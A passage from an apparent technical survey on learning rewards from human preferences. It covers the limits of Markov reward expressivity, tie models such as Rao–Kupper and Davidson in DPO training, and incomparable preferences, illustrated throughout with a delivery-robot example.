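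Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without using utilities. When γ(t) is 1, it requires the rater to be indifferent between two coin tosses. Both lead to A or B, but step t comes before A in one toss and before B in the other. Given the other four axioms, a Markov reward r that satisfies u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) exists if and only if this axiom holds.

Preferences that depend on the delivery robot's closest pass to a pedestrian can easily violate the axiom. Suppose the robot can finish a run by route A, which takes two minutes and passes someone at 0.5 m, or route B, which takes three minutes and keeps 1.5 m from everyone. A rater who judges runs by total time and closest pass may prefer B. But if the robot has already passed someone at 0.3 m, the same rater prefers A, because the closest pass will be 0.3 m on either route and A is faster.

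### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A year before this result, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approached the question from the side of the task. They considered three ways in which a designer might describe what an agent should do:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give all of them the same expected return and every other policy less. (In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ as long as each beats every unacceptable one.)
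- A partial ordering of policies, such as "great", "good" and "to avoid".
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which is closest to what raters provide in preference-based learning.

For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid. In a smaller version, the delivery robot travels along two blocks and chooses the left or right pavement in each. The state records only which block the robot is in. The rater wants it to stay on one side, so left-left and right-right are acceptable and the two mixed routes are not.

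Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left and right in the first block, L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second, and γ the discount factor. The two acceptable routes have returns of L₁ + γL₂ and R₁ + γR₂, and the two unacceptable ones have returns of L₁ + γR₂ and R₁ + γL₂. Each pair of returns adds up to L₁ + R₁ + γ(L₂ + R₂). The acceptable routes therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards and the discount factor.

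Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that determines whether a given task has a Markov reward. For each policy, it calculates how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so every statement such as "policy 1 is better than policy 2" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

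A linear program then searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. If the margin is positive, the program returns the rewards. Otherwise, it reports that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies outside the set that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If these policies are all worse, so is every other policy outside the set, because a series of single-state improvements leads from any policy to an optimal one.

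The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the task description, but a full ordering of policies may list an exponential number of them. The designer also has to know how the environment works. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets in each setting. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The problem therefore arises outside specially built examples, although a random set of policies is a poor model of what people want. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that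 giving the agent several rewards at once removes this limit, because for any set of deterministic policies there is a set of rewards that characterizes it.

A reward for going left would be enough if the robot needed only one good policy, because it would keep the robot on the left throughout, which the rater accepts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, agree that a Markov reward can make any chosen policy optimal, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal one. A reward that is right only about the best policy may misrank the policies that training does find.

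### Unlisted pairs and incomparable pairs

Abel and colleagues' results do not cover incomparability, although their paper uses the term "partial ordering". If the task lists one policy as better than, worse than or equal to another, the expected returns have to match that comparison, but they can be anything for a pair the task doesn't list.

Suppose a rater says only that F is better than F-minus. The algorithm may give F a return of 10, F-minus a return of 9 and S a return of 12, and this counts as success. This is reasonable if the designer has not yet asked about S. But if the rater has compared S with the other two runs and found it incomparable to both, the reward contradicts the rater by ranking S highest.

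If the definition required the reward to preserve incomparability, every task with an incomparable pair would be inexpressible for the trivial reason that a single score ranks every pair. (Abel and colleagues also describe a designer who ranks some policies and is "indifferent" to the rest, but indifference would require equal returns, which their constraints do not impose on unlisted pairs.)

The impossibility results therefore have a different source. For finitely many runs, some score always respects every strict preference and tie in a partial preorder, if it may order the incomparable pairs arbitrarily. But a Markov reward must produce the score by adding up independent steps, which is not always possible.

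### Best policies without a reward

An agent may have a best policy even when no reward function expresses the rater's preferences. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies this possibility with a model called the Direct Preference Process. The model consists of the possible observations, the possible actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment, and a preference relation on lotteries over complete trajectories. Both the agent's next observation and its actions may depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to.

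Their main theorem shows that an optimal policy exists if the preference relation is a total preorder and satisfies consistency, a weaker form of independence. Consistency requires that if lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, B remains at least as good after both are mixed with the same third lottery, although a strict preference may become a tie. The theorem does not require continuity.

The proof constructs the policy backwards from the last step, where the agent chooses an action that leads to a lottery at least as good as the alternatives. The agent then does the same one step earlier, with its later choices fixed. Consistency ensures that a better continuation never makes the whole plan worse. This procedure generalizes the Bellman equation to preferences without rewards. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not have such a generalization in 2012, but the theorem does not cover their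 preferences, which were partial, because it requires total ones.

One example in Colaço Carr and colleagues involves an unacceptable risk. In the robot's case, a rater puts every policy with any chance of a collision below every policy without one. The rater ranks the collision-free policies by average utility and the others only by their chance of a collision. Suppose this rater prefers F to S. If each comes with a 10% chance of a collision, the rater finds them equally bad. This violates independence, so no reward function expresses the preferences. An optimal policy still exists because the preferences are consistent.

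A complete and transitive ranking must also be consistent for a reward function to express it. Suppose the robot leaves the depot and a traffic light then turns green or red with equal probability. The rater wants the robot to sound its horn as rarely as possible, unless a lottery contains only runs in which the robot set off quietly and the light turned green. In that case, the rater wants the robot to sound its horn as much as possible.

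At the depot, the robot might still meet a red light under every policy, so the best plan is never to sound the horn. Once the robot has set off quietly and the light has turned green, only green-light runs remain and the best action is to sound the horn, so no policy is best at both moments. This example restates a counterexample by Colaço Carr and colleagues, and it depends on their requirement that an optimal policy remain best as the run unfolds. A designer who judged policies only from the depot could still call the silent policy optimal.

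Some theories exclude such reversals with a separate axiom. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes dynamic consistency. Under this axiom, if two plans begin in the same way and the first plan's continuation is at least as good as the second's in every state that may come next, then the first plan is at least as good now. Sounding the horn only on green is better than silence after a green light and no different from silence after a red one, so a dynamically consistent rater at the depot could not rank it below silence.

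Colaço Carr and colleagues also consider agents with limited memory. Under the conditions of their theorem, such an agent can behave optimally exactly when, for every group of histories it cannot tell apart, there is at least one action that is optimal after every history in the group.

### Several objectives, risk and what might have happened

Skalse and Abate examine three classes of task for which designers often want something other than a sum of rewards. In the first, the agent has several rewards, and a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns.

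Suppose the rule ranks each policy by the lower of its returns for speed and safety. A policy with returns of 4 and 4 then ranks above policies with 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. With weights of w and 1 − w, the two lopsided policies score 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of these scores is 5 or more, and the balanced policy scores 4, so no choice of w reproduces the ranking. Apart from special cases, the theorem also shows that a single reward cannot express strict priorities between objectives, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximizing one return subject to a minimum for another. All of these rules rank every pair of policies, so a single reward can fail to express preferences even when no policies are incomparable.

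The second class involves risk aversion. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually explain this with a utility that rises more slowly as the return increases, such as its square root. The certain return then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward adds up to such a utility on every possible trajectory, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already received, which the current state may not include.

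Tree-shaped environments are an exception. Only one path leads to each state in a tree, so the state determines the whole history. But a reward function designed for one tree-shaped environment may fail in another.

Tasks in the third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, depend on what the agent could have done. For instance, a designer may want the robot to always be able to return to the depot, whether or not it does. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalize the rest. But no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. Comparisons of video clips have a similar weakness, because a clip shows where the robot went but may not show whether it could have turned back.

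Agents may still be able to learn such tasks. Skalse and Abate cite specialized algorithms for all three classes, and suggest that if a rule is a smooth function of several expected returns, an algorithm could improve the policy by following that function's gradient. But they note that most methods for learning from human feedback, including Christiano and colleagues' method, fit a single Markov reward. These methods start from the wrong model if the rater has such a task in mind.

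### What a richer state repairs

Many of these failures disappear if the state contains more information. In the two-block example, the designer can record in the state which side the robot chose first and reward it for choosing the same side again. Another solution is a reward machine, a small set of internal states that tracks progress through the task and changes the reward based on that progress. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express a policy ordering like the one in the two-block example, which Markov rewards cannot express.

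Recording the entire history would fix every failure of temporal γ-indifference, but Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Often a summary of the history is enough, such as the smallest distance so far for the rater who cares about the closest pass, or the return so far for a risk-averse designer. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Ávila Pires and colleagues that uses a running summary of this kind for goals such as keeping the return within a range.

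More memory cannot fix a violation of independence. A designer might want the fastest policy with at most a 1% collision risk. Policy A takes four minutes with a 2% risk, and policy B takes nine minutes with no risk, so the designer prefers B. If each is mixed half and half with a third policy that also takes nine minutes with no risk, the mixture containing A averages 6.5 minutes with a 1% risk. That risk is allowed, so the designer now prefers this mixture to the one containing B, which still takes nine minutes. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal. The limit applies to the probability of a collision across all runs, which no record of a single run contains.

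In Bowling and colleagues' example of risk aversion, the two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. An agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total reward minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to their fifth axiom and recommend a larger state.

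That lets a reward function express the best policy, but not the complete ranking. If the penalty is four times the variance, a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1. But an even chance of 2 or 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is worse than a certain 1. Mixing each option equally with a certain 1 reverses the preference, so the objective also violates independence.

| Preference | Axiom it violates | Does a richer state help? |
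|---|---|---|
| Stay on one side of the street | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it records the first choice |
| Judge runs by total time and closest pass | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it records the smallest distance so far |
| Maximize the average square root of the return | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it records the return so far |
| Drive as fast as possible with at most a 1% collision risk | Independence and continuity | No |
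| Accept no extra collision risk for any gain in speed | Continuity | No |
| Always be able to return to the depot | None within one environment | Only for one known environment at a time |
| Leave S unranked against F and F-minus | Completeness | No |

Abel and Ho think researchers have so far studied only a small part of the possible axioms. Recent work has relaxed continuity and narrowed independence but has tended to keep completeness. Shakerinava and colleagues assume it, as does *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, and the axioms in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* imply it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can therefore encode only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. History-dependent rewards have the same limit, because they still add up to one number for each run.

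## Ties and near-ties

A total preorder allows ties but requires them to be transitive, which means that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. Outcomes that are exactly equally good satisfy this rule, but near-ties, where the difference is too small for the rater to notice or care about, often break it.

### Differences too small to notice

Run F of the delivery robot takes 4 minutes and run F-minus takes 4.5. Another 29 runs could fall between them, each one second slower than the last and otherwise identical. A rater who watches two neighbouring runs cannot tell which was faster and calls them equally good. If these ties were transitive, F would tie with F-minus, but the same rater clearly prefers F.

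The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the semiorder in 1956 to describe preferences like these. In its threshold form, every outcome has a utility U, and the rater notices only differences larger than a fixed margin ε:

A ≻ B if U(A) − U(B) > ε

Suppose a rater reports a tie when the utilities of two runs differ by ε or less. If ε is 1 and three runs have utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, the rater reports ties between neighbouring runs, which differ by 0.6, but prefers the first run to the last, because they differ by 1.2. No total preorder can represent these answers, because the two ties would require all three runs to be ranked equally, but one utility for each run and a single threshold can. Near-ties are therefore compatible with a single hidden score, though not with the assumption that raters report every difference in it.

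The same three utilities also reproduce the answers about the original delivery runs, if F gets 1.2, S gets 0.6 and F-minus gets 0. Those answers alone therefore don't show that S is unrankable (the next section covers how to tell the two cases apart). A fourth run can rule the threshold out. Suppose the rater prefers A to B and C to D. Both differences exceed ε, so together they exceed 2ε:

[U(A) − U(B)] + [U(C) − U(D)] = [U(A) − U(D)] + [U(C) − U(B)] > 2ε

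At least one of the differences on the right must then exceed ε, so the rater must prefer A to D or C to B. If the rater prefers F to F-minus and S to S-minus, but has no preference between either fast run and either safe one, no utilities with a fixed threshold fit the answers. Similar arithmetic rules out a chain A ≻ B ≻ C with a fourth run that ties with all three. For finitely many outcomes, any transitive strict preference without these two patterns can be represented by utilities with a fixed threshold.

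Near-ties can also mislead a designer during training. Suppose each update lets the robot pass pedestrians 5 cm closer, and raters compare each version only with the previous one. They report a tie every time, but after 20 updates the robot passes a metre closer. An occasional comparison with the first version would reveal the change.

This example also shows why it matters whether raters fail to notice a difference or don't care about it. People don't mind waiting one more second for a parcel. They may well mind the 5 cm difference, especially when the robot is already close, but they can't see it in a video. Raters will answer "equal" in both cases, and a reward model trained on those answers will treat both differences as unimportant.

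### Two formulas for ties

Real raters don't apply a threshold exactly, so a choice model needs to give ties a probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out the two best-known ways of adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper published one in 1967. They assumed that the rater perceives the difference in utility with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold α. Writing d for U(A) − U(B), this gives

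P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(d − α))]

P(B ≻ A) = 1 / [1 + exp(d + α)]

P(A ∼ B) = 1 − P(A ≻ B) − P(B ≻ A)

The curve for preferring A is the Bradley–Terry curve shifted by α. When α is 0, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Davidson proposed the other formula in 1970. He wanted the odds of A winning rather than B to be exp(d), as they are in the Bradley–Terry model, and the Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. He also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. Together these requirements give

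P(A ≻ B) = exp(d/2) / D

P(B ≻ A) = exp(−d/2) / D

P(A ∼ B) = θ / D

where D = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + θ, and the tie parameter θ controls how common ties are. (Chen and colleagues write θ as 2ν.) With θ = 1 and a difference of 0.2, D is 1.105 + 0.905 + 1 = 3.010, so the tie has a probability of 0.33. With a difference of 3, D is 4.482 + 0.223 + 1 = 5.705, and the tie still has a probability of 0.18.

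The table compares this model with a Rao–Kupper model whose threshold is 0.69, chosen so that two equally good runs tie a third of the time in both.

| Difference in utility | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Bradley–Terry | 0.55 | – | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | Davidson | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | Rao–Kupper | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Bradley–Terry | 0.95 | – | 0.05 |
| 3 | Davidson | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
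| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The models nearly agree about close pairs. For clearly different runs, Davidson's predicts more than twice as many ties. It may suit raters who sometimes press "equal" without looking carefully, while the Rao–Kupper model fits better if ties come from the limits of perception. (Drago and colleagues build on a formula of Davidson's kind to handle incomparable runs.)

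### What training does with a near-tie

Designers treat near-ties in at least five ways, and each loses something.

| Treatment | What the program stores | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | One run as the winner | The fact that the runs were close |
| Label it one half | Half a win for each run | The difference between one rater's tie and an even split among raters |
| Discard it | Nothing | The evidence that the utilities are close |
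| Weight it by strength | A winner with a small weight | Most of the evidence that the utilities are close |
| Model it | A tie, as a separate answer | The rater's reason for calling a tie |

Christiano and colleagues labelled ties as one half, but discarding them is common for language models. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar responses. The developers of Qwen2 had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, so close pairs rarely entered the training data. Chen and colleagues also cite a method by Amini and colleagues in which the required gap in scores includes an offset that depends on the strength of the preference. If the offset is the same for every pair, this method matches the Rao–Kupper formula for clear preferences, but it has no term for ties.

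The treatment of ties also affects the size of the differences between learned utilities. Suppose A's true utility is 1 higher than B's, and raters follow Davidson's model with θ = 1. They choose A 51% of the time, B 19% of the time and call a tie otherwise. If the program discards the ties, A wins 73% of the remaining answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula recovers the correct difference of 1. If it counts each tie as half a win, A's share is 66% and the learned difference is only 0.66. If raters are forced to choose and pick at random when they would have called a tie, the result is the same on average as counting half-wins, but noisier.

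Suppose instead that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model in the table. Half-labels then give a difference of 0.90, while discarding the ties gives 1.31. So discarding ties is harmless if raters follow the Davidson model, but exaggerates differences if they follow the Rao–Kupper model. A dataset that omits ties can't be used to tell which model the raters follow.

In the Rao–Kupper case, the exaggeration adds 33% to a true difference of 0.2 but 21% to a true difference of 3. When policies' outcomes depend on chance, this uneven stretching can change which policy has the highest average utility. Stretching every difference by the same percentage wouldn't matter, since the unit of utility is arbitrary.

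### Training language models on tied pairs

Chen and colleagues tested the two formulas in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by dividing the trained model's probability of giving it by the original model's, taking the logarithm and multiplying by a constant β. It then uses this score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

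For one experiment, Chen and colleagues had a language model produce 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations of each sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They built a smaller French–English set the same way, with about 800 of each. A third experiment used human comparisons of summaries, which had no recorded ties, so they trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest gap in scores for each prompt as a tie. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

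Adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. Models trained on the same data with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula performed about as well as models trained with DPO on clear pairs only, and they stayed closer to the original model.

Ties hold a model near its starting point because ideal DPO training preserves the original odds between tied responses, as Nash learning did for F and S. If raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, training multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). This factor is 1 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.6 and β is 0.5, it is 1.5² = 2.25.

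Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models could tell tied pairs from pairs with a clear preference on new Chinese–English data. They classified each pair with the Rao–Kupper formula, and the table shows the results for β = 0.1.

| Training | Clear pairs recognized | Tied pairs recognized | Standard deviation of score gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
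| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The Davidson version, with its own classification rule, had a similar overall accuracy (73.8%, against 73.1% for Rao–Kupper). The gap of 13 in the last column means near-certainty in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model trained only on clear pairs often predicted a near-certain winner between two translations of almost the same quality. Its average gap was close to zero only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

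In these experiments, ordinary DPO had no label for a tie, so Chen and colleagues marked the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. Its poor results are therefore evidence against forced choices, but not against labels of one half. No person called any of these pairs a tie. An automatic score or an earlier model rated them as close, which may not match what raters find hard to separate. Chen and colleagues also fixed the tie parameters so that equal responses would tie half the time, rather than tuning them.

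Other researchers have reported similar benefits. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) train Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B with another version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes ties, and report better results than with DPO. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses a formula that accounts for ties in a reward model for generated video, because the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gave tied videos clearly different scores. It sets the tie parameter to 5. In the Rao–Kupper formula, where the corresponding parameter is exp(α), this value would give two equally good videos a two-thirds chance of tying.

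### Ties that a designer makes on purpose

Ties can also train a reward model to ignore irrelevant features. Suppose the robot happened to drive better on sunny days, so that sunny clips won most comparisons. The reward model may then learn to reward sunshine. Adding a pair of clips showing the same drive in sunshine and in rain, and labelling each the winner equally often, will push the value the model assigns to sunshine towards zero.

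*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a method of collecting pairs of equal value and adding them to the data, either with random labels or twice, once with each option preferred. The training formula does not change. More ordinary comparisons would not solve the problem, because they would contain the same link between sunshine and good driving.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties are worth adding. They alter an irrelevant feature of a preferred response while keeping its content roughly the same, then pair the altered response with the original as a tie. Training on the tie pulls the model's scores for the two responses together with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the current gap between the scores. This factor is 0.96 for a gap of 4, 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0 when the scores are already equal,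 so the model learns nothing from ties it already scores as equal.

Training on one tie can also increase the model's overall reliance on irrelevant features, because it changes how the model weighs other features. Moya and colleagues derive a more exact measure that accounts for this, but it requires much more computation. Under some simplifying assumptions, choosing the ties with the largest gaps is the best option when only the gaps are known. In their experiments, well-chosen ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

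This depends on the pairs being truly equal in value. If rain makes pavements slippery, so the robot should drive differently, the sunshine example removes a distinction the robot needs.

### Avoiding questions that raters cannot answer

Another approach is to avoid asking about near-ties. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with clips from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. Its program represents each clip as a point in an abstract space. It learns to move clips apart if raters could choose between them and together if raters found them too similar. Training also places winning clips near other winning clips and losing clips near other losing ones. The program then favours new pairs at distances where raters have usually been able to choose.

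Most of the tests used a simulated rater that skips a pair of clips when their total rewards differ by less than some fraction of an average clip's reward. This rule captures near-ties better than the B-Pref rule, which skips pairs with low totals. With the fraction set to one half, the simulated rater could answer 76% of CLARIFY's questions about a dial-turning task and 63% about a hammering task. It could answer only 32% and 13%, respectively, of the questions from OPRL, a rival method that asks about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Reward models may disagree most about pairs that are nearly equal, which could help explain why Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by disagreement sometimes did worse than picking at random.

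Mu and colleagues also used human raters, who gave 100 answers in each of three training runs on a simulated walking task.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the raters could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that agreed with the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained agent | 421 | 266 |

The 10-point difference in answerable questions is only slightly larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 8.5 points for CLARIFY and 6.2 for OPRL). The 20-point difference in accuracy is clearer, since the standard deviations there are 9.2 and 4.7. In a separate test with three tasks, raters answered more questions, and did so more accurately, as the difference in return grew. This supports using a threshold to simulate raters.

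Still, asking only about the clearest pairs is a poor strategy. When Mu and colleagues selected the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial-turning task and from 68% to 49% on a task of sweeping an object into a hole. They suspect the selected pairs were too similar to one another.

### Noise or information about scale

Filtering is easiest to justify when the designer only needs to know which outcome is better. If two runs differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the better one wins 55% of comparisons. Raters would have to compare the pair about 400 times before that 5-point lead over an even split was twice its standard error. Their answers are more useful on pairs that differ by 3, where the better run wins 95% of the time. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal runs also does little harm.

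The opposing argument is that easy comparisons give the least information about the size of a difference. If A wins with probability p, the information one answer gives about the utility gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.045 for a gap of 3.

Ties are even more valuable when the rater never errs. That rater's strict preferences show only the order of the outcomes. But if A beats C and B ties with both, the difference between A and C is more than one threshold and at most two. The threshold becomes a unit, and longer chains of runs can measure larger differences. The designer needs these measurements to choose between fast and careful driving.

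In practice, the smallest difference a rater notices may not be a constant unit. A rater who notices ten extra seconds in a 4-minute delivery may miss them in a 40-minute one, although the customer's extra wait is the same. Chains of near-ties also can't measure the most important difference in the delivery example, between a near miss with a pedestrian and a collision, because every rater notices that step, however gradually the robot's passes get closer.

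Forcing raters to choose between two similar responses is useful only if they still pick the better one slightly more often than chance. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that they do for any real difference, while a rater with a strict threshold chooses at random when the difference is below it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants confirmed most of their weak preferences three days later, which suggests that these preferences contain some signal. But a habit such as preferring longer responses would produce the same consistency, even if the longer responses were no better.

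The two positions are easier to reconcile if the designer decides separately which pairs to show raters and how to use their answers. Avoiding close pairs saves the raters' time, but once a rater has reported a tie, discarding it saves no time and may distort the scale. CLARIFY, the clearest example of filtering here, keeps the ties and uses them to learn which clips are similar.

Keeping ties helps only if the label "tie" means that two outcomes are close. CLARIFY treats every skipped pair as too similar to compare, so if a rater skipped S against F, it would learn that the safe run resembles the fast one. The same problem arises in a translation experiment that Chen presented with the 2025 version of the paper. The experiment counted two translations as tied when different quality measures ranked them in opposite orders. Training on these pairs with the tie formulas improved the results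 on every measure, so the label was useful. But each translation was better than the other in some respect, and those differences could have been large.

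## Pairs that cannot be ranked

A rater who skips the comparison between runs S and F may have found them nearly equal, or may have found each much better than the other in a different respect. The stored answer is the same in both cases, so the designer has to ask the rater about a third run to tell the two cases apart.

### The small-improvement test

The third run is a slightly better or slightly worse version of one of the first two. F-minus, which is half a minute slower than F and otherwise the same, will do. The argument has four premises:

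1. The rater prefers neither S nor F.
2. The rater prefers F to F-minus.
3. The rater does not prefer S to F-minus.
4. If S and F were equally good to the rater, and F better than F-minus, the rater would prefer S to F-minus.

The last three imply that S and F are not equally good to the rater. Since the rater prefers neither, they are incomparable.

Premise 4 follows from transitivity. If S is as good as F, and F is at least as good as F-minus, then S is at least as good as F-minus. If F-minus were also at least as good as S, it would be at least as good as F, which contradicts premise 2. So S is strictly better than F-minus.

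The philosopher Ruth Chang gave the argument its usual name, although others had used versions of it before her. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats the same pattern as the mark of what he calls incommensurable options. Neither option is better than the other, and some third option is better than only one of them.

Near-ties can produce the same three answers if the rater has a fixed threshold of noticeable difference, as in the previous section. The designer can check this by making F worse a second time. Suppose the rater also prefers F-minus to a five-minute run that is otherwise the same. Each step down exceeds the threshold ε, so the five-minute run is more than 2ε below F. If S is within ε of F, then S is more than ε above the five-minute run, and the rater should prefer S. A rater who still can't rank S against the five-minute run does not have a single fixed threshold.

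With more comparisons, a designer can map the whole range of 0.3 m runs that the rater cannot rank against S. Suppose the rater prefers S to every 0.3 m run longer than seven minutes, prefers every 0.3 m run shorter than three minutes to S, and cannot decide about the runs between. The rater can tell F from F-minus, so if each second matters equally, the threshold is less than 30 seconds. A near-tie could then leave S unranked over a range of at most a minute, so it cannot explain a range of four minutes.

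A wide range still doesn't prove that the rater has no ranking. A rater may easily see that one run was 30 seconds faster but find it very hard to judge how many minutes an extra 1.2 metres of space for a pedestrian is worth. Even a rater with a definite view might need an hour to find it. More time and information would let such a rater rank the pair, but if a rater still can't rank it, the designer can't rule out that another hour would have been enough.

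Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, describe a laboratory version of the test, run by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in which people could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both options open for a week. Committing came with a small bonus. Someone who finds the lottery and the cash equally good should take the bonus, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted a refusal as a sign of incomplete preferences. But someone might also refuse because they expect to know better in a week.

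### Missing information and conflicting criteria

These doubts reflect two different reasons for leaving a pair unranked, a distinction Drago and colleagues take from a 1995 paper by Alexis Tsoukiàs and Philippe Vincke. The first is that the information is incomplete, the question is ambiguous or the person is being somewhat irrational. The second is that the person sees a conflict between the alternatives themselves. The economist Amartya Sen drew a similar line in 1997, calling incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values.

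If the camera missed the moment when the robot passed the pedestrian, a rater may be unable to rank F against S until somebody supplies the distance, so the gap in the ranking is tentative. The gap looks assertive if the rater knows both times and both distances and still can't say which run was better.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person cannot rank a pair because their goals conflict or because they lack information. Someone struggling to weigh speed against safety may sincerely say that they need more information. Drago and colleagues study only conflicting goals, and they note that practical methods avoid the question by discarding both kinds of answer.

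### Must a rational rater rank everything?

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that does not require every pair of options to be comparable. He thought all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices involve situations a person will never face, and others are too complicated for anyone to have an honest intuition about them.

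His most useful example involves drinks. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the percentages are reversed. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, there must be one exact percentage at which this person is indifferent. Aumann saw nothing irrational in declining to name it. The rater who cannot place S between three and seven minutes is in the same position. Without completeness, Aumann could still construct a utility that gives a preferred option a higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. (The next section takes up representations that avoid this by using several utilities.)

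A forced choice between S and F does not show that the rater can rank them. The usual objection is that choices reveal preferences, so a rater who picks one must have found it at least as good as the other. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that this inference needs preferences to be complete, which is what the objection was meant to establish. If preferences may be incomplete, an undecided rater can also pick one, and the pick shows only that they did not find it worse.

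Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases at all. Drago and colleagues read him as making the stronger claim that forcing the choice itself violates the person's rationality. The worry has some support from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote in 1957 that people often produce intransitive choices when they force themselves to choose between inherently incomparable things. If so, data from forced choices would contain contradictions that the rater's actual preferences don't.

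The objection is right that, in practice, someone must eventually decide how much speed to trade for distance, because the robot has to drive somehow. But they should make that decision deliberately rather than infer it from the arbitrary clicks of a contractor who had no view. Another argument, that agents with incomplete preferences can be led step by step into a worse outcome, belongs in the later discussion of choosing among policies.

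Choices can reveal a gap if the designer looks at more than one of them. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that observed choices can distinguish the two states in their title once we relax a standard consistency axiom, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a rater may mark every acceptable run in a set:

| Runs on offer | Runs the rater accepts |
|---|---|
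| F, F-minus | F |
| S, F | Both |
| S, F-minus | Both |
| S, F, F-minus | S and F |

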